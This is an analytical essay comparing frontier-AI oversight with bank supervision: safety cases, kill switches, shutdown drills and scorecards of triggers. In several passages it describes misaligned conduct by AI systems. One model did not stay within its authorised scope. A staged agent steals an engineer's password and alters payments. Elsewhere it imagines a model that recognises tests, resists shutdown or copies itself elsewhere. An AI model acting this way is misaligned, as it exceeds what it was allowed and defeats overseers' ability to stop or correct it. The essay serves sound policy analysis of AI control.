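The 35 seconds begin only when a person or monitoring system gives the order. OpenAI's August targets allowed 30 minutes to raise an alert after a concern surfaced, and another 30 for staff to decide whether it was a false alarm. A team that met both targets could therefore take an hour to give the order, and Control Room's delay would be about 1% of the total. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent tests of the 35-second figure and has not disclosed how often it has used the system or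 how many false alerts led to a stop.

| Element | What it shows | How a developer could inflate it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of activity monitored | How much of the model's work could trigger an alert | Count millions of harmless chats, or leave hard-to-monitor systems out of the total |
| Detection rate on staged cases | Whether monitors recognise known kinds of violation | Stage obvious cases, or tune the monitors to them |
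| Testers' time to defeat safeguards | The effort an attacker needs | Hire weak testers, limit their access, or count idle hours |
| Unresolved objections | How much of the argument is still in dispute | Merge objections, lower their severity, or invite fewer critics |
| Time to shut down or withdraw | Whether staff can limit the damage once they decide to act | Start the clock at the order instead of at the first violation |

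The number of objections is the most misleading of the five measures. A safety case with 16 recorded objections may come from a more careful team than one with two. An inspector would learn more by asking who raised each objection and whether that person agrees that the company has answered it.

### What the developers write now

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* came out on 28 September 2026, the day news broke that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. It sets out what OpenAI thinks developers should document before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody designed.

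An inspector could check compliance with several of the guidelines. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists tamper-proof storage for agents' transcripts, and tracking of whether models recognise tests, with levels at which a run may not go ahead. It also notes that the guidelines do not cover the use of a finished model, inside or outside the company. According to ITHome's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review each case, and any one of them could veto the run. If nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

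OpenAI would also record staff dissents explaining how the run might go wrong. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, considers the list far ahead of existing practice but does not think the whole list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempt by a model as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it, which would put near misses on record.

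By November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. That makes the safety case a working control, because a job without approval should not start. But the people who approve the cases work for OpenAI, which wants the jobs to run.

Anthropic publishes risk reports that end in a verbal rating such as "very low" or "low". In its pilot report, in October 2025, it considered whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage work in a way that contributed to a later catastrophe, and rated the risk as very low but not completely negligible. METR reviewed the report and broadly agreed with the rating, but criticised some of the reasoning and evidence. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to produce regular risk reports and engage at least one independent evaluator who publishes a review.

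Outside reviewers have only begun their work at OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in its alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models as they train. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions.

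Critics think the reviewers will see too little. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This matters for safety cases because the employee most likely to know of a missing objection may not be on the list. OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

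### Whether two ratings can be compared

A supervisor could not rank Anthropic and OpenAI by their published ratings, because the ratings describe different things. The levels in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describe what a model could do. A "High" model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" one could open new routes. Anthropic's "very low" describes the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. The same model could therefore be Critical on OpenAI's scale and very low on Anthropic's.

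Even if both companies rated remaining risk, they could mean different things by the same word. In 1951 American intelligence analysts reported a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who ran the office that wrote the report, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. American intelligence agencies now attach percentages to such terms, but "very unlikely" covers anything from 5% to 20%, and few people would call even a 5% chance of catastrophe very low.

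Developers could adopt a similar table, in which "very low" might mean less than 1 in 10,000 a year. They would also have to agree on which harms count, over what period, and whether to include harm that a rival's model would have enabled anyway. A standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form by early 2027 could write these definitions. Even then, a rating of "very low" would be only as reliable as the probability estimate it was based on.

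Hours after Amodei published his outline for legislation on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to pass a set level. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they would base these levels on perplexity and other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A perplexity of four means the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely options.

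Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and that it misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own values, but they come from internal code, and outsiders can't verify them. At best, officials could use perplexity to decide when to demand a safety case, which they would still have to judge by reading it.

### How a recession becomes a capital ratio

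Bank stress tests do end in a number. Each year the Federal Reserve invents a severe recession and estimates what it would do to the largest American banks. In the 2025 scenario, unemployment rose to 10% and house prices fell by a third. The Federal Reserve applies its own models to each bank's data, projects income and losses for nine quarters, and finds the lowest point that the capital ratio reaches. Applied to the example bank, with invented loss rates and no tax, the calculation runs as follows:

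| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Equity at the start | 5.2 |
| Income before loan losses, nine quarters | + 1.8 |
| Losses on mortgages, 3% of 40 | − 1.2 |
| Losses on company loans, 6% of 40 | − 2.4 |
| Equity at the lowest point | 3.4 |
| Capital ratio at the lowest point, with risk-weighted assets still at 52 | 6.5% |

The bank stays above the 4.5% minimum, and the drop from 10% to 6.5% also sets its requirement. For a large bank, the Federal Reserve replaces the standard 2.5-point buffer with the projected fall plus a year of planned dividends when that sum is larger. If this bank planned no dividends, its buffer would be 3.5 points and it would need a ratio of at least 8% in ordinary times.

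A stress test can still use the wrong scenario. Interest rates stayed low in the severe recession scenario that the Federal Reserve designed in early 2022, which would have helped a bank with many long-dated bonds. Silicon Valley Bank was not yet in the test, but its bond holdings would have looked safe. The Belgian and French bank Dexia passed the European stress test in July 2011, and governments had to break it up that October.

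### A drill that the company has not rehearsed

Hughes wants examiners to run stress tests on frontier developers, using scenarios in which AI systems have gained control of electricity grids, payment systems or transport. Each company would have to prove, without seeing the scenarios beforehand, that its staff could override the system by hand or shut it down. He takes the idea from the Federal Reserve, which he says keeps its scenarios secret so that banks can't rehearse. In practice the Fed publishes them months before the results, though traditionally after the date of the balance sheets it tests. In October 2025, after banking groups had sued over the lack of openness, the Fed proposed taking public comments on both its models and its scenarios.

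A bigger difference is that the results of Hughes's tests could not be combined. Loan losses and trading losses are both in dollars, so the Federal Reserve can subtract them from the same equity. If a developer stopped an agent in a simulated payment system after 12 minutes and another in a simulated power grid after 40, nobody could meaningfully add the two times or say which was worse. Nor could anyone calculate the developer's remaining margin, as they can for the example bank, which has two points of capital above the minimum.

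Evacuation drills for airliners are useful even without such a number. To certify a new type, the manufacturer generally has to show that everyone aboard can get out within 90 seconds, in the dark, with half the exits blocked and without knowing in advance which ones will work. In 2006, 873 people left an Airbus A380 in 78 seconds. The test shows that an evacuation has worked once under conditions the manufacturer did not choose. It does not estimate the chance of a crash, and a faster time does not prove that one aircraft is safer overall than another.

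An examiner could stage the AI version in an isolated copy of a developer's systems:

1. The examiner chooses a scenario that staff have not seen, such as an agent that has obtained an engineer's password and is altering payment orders.
2. A script or a human plays the agent, and the clock starts at its first forbidden action.
3. Staff have to notice, decide and act with their normal tools and whoever is on duty.
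4. The clock stops when every copy has stopped and the stolen password no longer works.
5. The developer fails if it takes longer than a limit fixed beforehand, or if a forbidden payment goes through.

A shutdown drill doesn't require anyone to estimate the probability of its scenario. Because it tests the staff and the shutdown software, it matters much less whether a model can tell that it is in a test. Every developer could face the same scenario on the same day, and a failure would be hard to explain away. If an examiner had staged such a drill at OpenAI in August, it might well have exposed the weakness that left a run going for two and a half hours in September, when the shutdown failed even though detection had worked. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026, would require developers to maintain the ability to shut their models down, and drills would be a natural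 way to check that they had it.

Passing the drill would prove less, because a script does not resist being stopped, whereas a capable model might copy itself elsewhere or do its damage in the first minute. A developer also can't withdraw a model that the public has already downloaded. For grids and payment systems, Hughes also wants to test whether the service can keep running after the model is stopped. That depends on whether the customer's own staff still know how to do the work by hand, so an examiner would have to include the customer in the drill.

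## Linking imperfect indicators to supervisory action

A developer that fails a shutdown drill may simply promise to do better unless somebody has decided in advance what must happen next. Since 1991, American banking law has required regulators to take set steps as a bank's capital falls, a system known as prompt corrective action. Congress adopted it because critics had blamed regulators for acting too slowly and weakly in the savings and loan crisis. According to the FDIC, the system's aim is to resolve a troubled bank's problems at the least long-term loss to the deposit insurance fund.

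### Five categories for banks

The OCC's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2013), the rule for national banks, uses four ratios. Three divide a measure of capital by risk-weighted assets, and the fourth, the leverage ratio, uses average total assets instead. Total capital is tier 1 capital plus weaker items such as some long-term debt.

| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 | Common equity | Leverage | What must follow |
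|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more | No dividend that would leave the bank undercapitalised |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more | The same |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 6% | Below 4.5% | Below 4% | A plan within 45 days to restore capital, limits on growth, official approval for expansion, closer monitoring |
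| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 4% | Below 3% | Below 3% | Limits on senior executives' pay as well |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | | | Limits on activities and on some debt payments, and closure, generally within 90 days |

A bank moves down a category if any one ratio falls below the line, so a strong ratio cannot make up for a weak one. The example bank starts well capitalised, with a total capital ratio of 10% and a leverage ratio of 5.2%. Its loss of 3 in the bad year cuts the leverage ratio to 2.3%, and the bank skips two categories to become significantly undercapitalised. A further loss of about 0.3 would make it critically undercapitalised. A bank that fails to submit its plan on time also drops to the stricter treatment, which removes the advantage of stalling.

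The rule leaves officials some room for judgement, but only to treat a bank more strictly. After notice and an opportunity for a hearing, the OCC can treat a bank as if it were one category lower because it is in an unsafe condition or has not corrected a poor examiners' grade for asset quality, management, earnings or liquidity. The OCC cannot use this power to move a bank into the bottom category.

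### Whether the steps came in time

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied the system's first severe test in *Bank Regulation* (2011). From January 2006 to September 2010, 569 banks fell into the three lowest categories, and 270 of them failed. Every failure cost the insurance fund money. The median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1% at the 25 banks that failed without entering the process. After allowing for the banks' condition, GAO estimated that the process reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant.

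That is weak evidence of benefit, but the test was also weak because 25 banks are too few to reveal a modest effect and the comparison leaves out banks that raised capital to stay clear of the thresholds. FDIC officials told GAO that banks often hold extra capital for this reason. However, few of the banks that did enter the process recovered. Of the 299 that had not failed, only 30 were open, above the thresholds and off the FDIC's list of problem banks at the end of the period.

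GAO's main explanation is that capital falls late, because borrowers miss payments for months before a bank records the loss. Most of the failures came in 2009 and 2010, but at the end of 2007 troubled loans already made up 3.18% of assets at banks that later failed, compared with 1.00% at healthy ones. Nearly half the banks that went through the process and failed had been undercapitalised for two quarters or less.

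Regulators had put 82.5% of the 252 failed banks that GAO checked on a watch list in the two years before they failed, and the median bank failed 631 days after it was listed. But GAO found that regulators often took no enforcement action, or acted in the last days. The compulsory steps depended on an indicator that changed late, and officials could wait when earlier indicators showed trouble. GAO recommended that regulators consider additional triggers, and 23 of the 29 experts it surveyed wanted changes to the system. The 631 days suggest how much time an early trigger could have gained.

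Regulators still valued the process. It helped them close banks despite pressure to be lenient, and the 90-day limit gave buyers time to inspect a bank, which raised their bids.

### What happens when a developer crosses a line

Koessler and colleagues recount that at a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without safeguards. Each company chose its own thresholds and the consequences of reaching them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires adequate safeguards before a model rated High is released, and also during development if a model is rated Critical. Senior managers make the decisions, advised by an internal safety group. The framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under the framework, OpenAI rated Astra Critical for hacking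 in September 2026 and limited its full abilities to a small group of testers.

In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy a promise to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The concern behind this is reasonable, because a company that pauses alone may lose the lead to a less careful one. But whether Anthropic pauses now depends partly on how far behind its rivals are, which has nothing to do with how dangerous its own model is, whereas a bank's minimum capital ratio does not fall when other banks are short of capital.

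The companies did stop work several times in 2026, on their own decision:

- In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it meant to deploy. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.
- Anthropic said at the end of August that it had halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.
- During its 11-day halt in September, OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.
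- Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.
- Anthropic moved the start of its next model's main training from November to January. According to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026), Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if safety or security progress was unsatisfactory.

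These pauses are evidence that developers will sometimes accept a disadvantage for safety. But they depended on managers' confidence, which outsiders cannot compare with a published level. InfoCom reports that OpenAI complained about having to pause without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. OpenAI wants the first shared threshold to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), but it left open who would enforce the limits.

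The EU's code of practice is more demanding. For each of four dangers (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, hacking and harmful manipulation), a signatory must define risk tiers, based mainly on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above the level the model has reached. The signatory then applies its acceptance criteria to each risk, with a safety margin for errors in its evaluations and safeguards. If a risk is unacceptable, the signatory must not go ahead until it has reduced the risk, and may have to restrict or withdraw the model. But the code doesn't set the tiers itself, so two signatories can set very different ones and both comply.

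| Line crossed | What follows | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| A bank's ratio falls below a minimum | The steps in the first table | Congress, in advance |
| OpenAI rates a model High or Critical | Safeguards before release, or already during development | OpenAI's managers |
| Anthropic judges its safeguards inadequate | No promised pause unless it has a significant lead | Anthropic |
| A signatory of the EU code finds a risk unacceptable | More safeguards, or no release | The signatory first, though the Commission can order a restriction or recall under the AI Act |
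| AISI finds a dangerous ability | Nothing compulsory | The developer |
| A US model appears dangerous | No dedicated federal power to block it, though export controls served that purpose in June | The Commerce Department |

In Britain, the parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps, including missing risk thresholds and the lack of power to halt deployment. AISI is not a regulator, so nothing guarantees action when its assessment differs from the company's.

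American proposals differ most on this point. Khan explains that under OpenAI's June framework, CAISI would have to evaluate a model before release but could not block the release. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would go much further. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that authorities could stop the training or deployment of a model whose safeguards did not match its abilities. They could also extend the proposed wait before a much stronger model may help build its successor. Anthropic is testing a 14-day version of this wait. The rule would also need to define what counts as helping to build a successor, and Lorica asks whether using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline would count.

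### Several indicators with agreed consequences

As a middle position between a single ratio and an examiner's free judgement, officials would keep several imperfect indicators separate, set a trigger for each, and agree beforehand on a limited action for each breach. A breach would only have to justify the next step, such as cutting an agent's internet access for a month, rather than establish that a model is too dangerous to exist. This requires much less of the measurements than Mehta's scheme does.

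British nuclear regulators combine fixed lines with judgement. They class a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million, leaving a wide range in between. For AI, Koessler and colleagues warn that a limit on estimated risk could give companies a reason to produce low estimates.

The scorecard below is an illustration. All its triggers are invented, and no regulator or developer uses it.

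| Indicator | Trigger | Action | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation result | The model takes over a defended test network in more than 10% of runs | No general release until outside testers have checked the safeguards against hacking | The model may recognise the test |
| Incident rate | More than 20 unauthorised actions per million internal agent-hours, corrected for missed cases | Agents lose open internet access until the rate has stayed below 20 for two months | The estimate of missed cases comes from staged violations, which resemble known failures |
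| Monitoring coverage | More than 1% of internal agent activity is unmonitored | Unmonitored jobs stop within a day | The developer may leave hard-to-monitor systems out of the total |
| Depth of independent testing | Fewer than 1,000 weighted hours on the current model | Only the safety and security teams may use it | Hours count equally whether or not testers find a fault |
| Shutdown drill | Any copy still runs 15 minutes after the first forbidden action | Long-running agents with network access stop until the developer passes a new drill | A scripted agent does not resist |

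Suppose a developer does well on everything except the drill, where staff need an hour to stop every copy. To add up its results, a supervisor needs a common scale. A simple one gives 10 points for a result exactly on the trigger, gives 20 for a result twice as good or better, and scores other results in proportion.

| Indicator | Trigger | Developer's result | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover of test network | 10% | 5% (2 of 40 runs) | 20 |
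| Incidents per million hours | 20 | 16 | 12.5 |
| Unmonitored activity | 1% | 0.5% | 20 |
| Independent testing | 1,000 hours | 1,500 hours | 15 |
| Shutdown time | 15 minutes | 60 minutes | 2.5 |
| Total | 50 | | 70 |

A developer exactly on every trigger would score 50, so this one passes comfortably with 70. It would still pass, with 67.5, if its staff never managed to stop the agent. In the total, 500 extra hours of testing make up for a slow shutdown, although the testing would not stop an agent that had escaped.

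If the worst row decides, the developer fails. It must stop its long-running agents with network access until it passes a new drill, but the rest of its work continues. Prompt corrective action likewise goes by a bank's weakest ratio, and examiners' overall CAMELS grade isn't an average either. The worst-row rule is better here because each row covers a different safeguard. Adding up the rows would make sense if they were estimates of the same quantity, such as several tests of hacking ability.

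### Improving a score without improving safety

A bank can stay above its capital thresholds by adding equity, which also covers losses. Similarly, the surest way for a developer to pass an unannounced drill is to be able to stop its models quickly. But a developer can raise its evaluation score by training a model on tasks like those in the test.

The supervisor should therefore run the evaluations itself, or choose who does, and draw tasks from a secret pool that changes each quarter. Some tasks would have to carry over from one quarter to the next so that officials could compare results. A developer that refused access would fail that indicator, much as a bank without a capital plan moves to stricter treatment.

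Who chooses the testers matters because developers now hire most of them. METR staff member Rif Saurous told California senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that a panel advising Governor Gavin Newsom suggested the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors. The panel also suggested licensing auditors and making developers show that they can shut their models down.

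### False alarms and thin testing

The worst-row rule can often flag safe developers by chance. Suppose a safe developer has a 5% chance of failing each row by chance in any quarter. With five independent rows, it has a 23% chance of at least one false alarm that quarter and a 64% chance over a year. GAO describes the same difficulty for banks, where a low threshold burdens healthy banks and a high threshold misses failing ones.

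Officials could soften this by repeating a failed test within two weeks and imposing the full restriction only after a second failure. The chance of a false restriction would fall to about 1% a quarter. But a real fault that each test catches 80% of the time would escape the full restriction 36% of the time, up from 20% with a single test. A failed drill should probably trigger the full restriction without a repeat, because chance is unlikely to explain every copy of an agent taking an hour to stop.

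Too little testing causes the opposite error. The developer's 5% takeover rate comes from two successes in 40 runs, and the 95% interval reaches 17%. If the supervisor compared the upper end of the interval with the 10% trigger, much as Mehta uses upper estimates, the developer would fail that row as well. With ten successes in 200 runs, the upper end would be 9% and the developer would pass. The extra 160 runs would cost about $27,000, at $168 each. Treating thin evidence more strictly therefore gives a safe developer a reason to allow more testing, which it can do cheaply.

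### Thresholds that go out of date

Bank thresholds can last for decades. When GAO reported in 2011, a well-capitalised bank needed a tier 1 ratio of 6%. Regulators published the current 8% requirement, along with the new common equity ratio, in 2013, five years after the financial crisis. AI supervisors could not wait that long to revise their thresholds. AISI's hardest range went from unsolved to reliably solved within months, so no model would have set off a 10% trigger at first, but the strongest would soon have set it off every time.

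Each threshold could carry an expiry date, perhaps six months away, by which the supervisor has to confirm or replace it. Much depends on what happens if the supervisor misses that date. OpenAI's June framework would let a developer release its model if CAISI missed its deadline, and Khan points out that the requirement would bind only as far as CAISI had enough staff to keep up. If the old threshold stayed in force instead, developers would have a reason to support a well-staffed agency, but officials could delay a model's release by doing nothing. A short extension, after which the supervisor had to defend the old threshold publicly, would limit both problems.

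### Disputes and overrides

A developer that fails a test will often blame the test, and sometimes it will be right, since AISI has found configuration errors in its own tests. The OCC's procedure is a useful model for handling these disputes. The OCC normally gives a bank at least 14 days to respond before it imposes discretionary measures. In urgent cases, its directive takes effect immediately. The bank then has 14 days to appeal, and the OCC has 60 days to consider the appeal. The directive normally stays in force in the meantime. Sixty days is a long time for an AI company, so an AI supervisor would need a faster review.

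The California panel proposes something similar for emergencies. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, state officials with compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe could stop a model at once, and its developer could ask a court to suspend the order. Officials, who do not yet have this power, would have to use the least restrictive measure and lift it once the danger had passed.

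Clear triggers would also protect companies from officials. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, warns that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits. With a scorecard, an official who restricted a model would have to say which row of it the model had failed, which nobody had to do in June.

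Officials will sometimes have good reasons to waive an action, for example if a hospital depends on agents that would have to stop after a failed drill. The action should therefore take effect automatically unless a named official publishes the reason for the waiver and its end date. The failing banks on GAO's watch lists could wait for months without anyone having to explain why, and FINMA's concession to Credit Suisse lasted for years. Some details would have to stay secret, because an account of how an agent escaped could help an attacker. The supervisor could still publish the row, the result and the length of the waiver, so that outsiders could see whether one company received most of the waivers.
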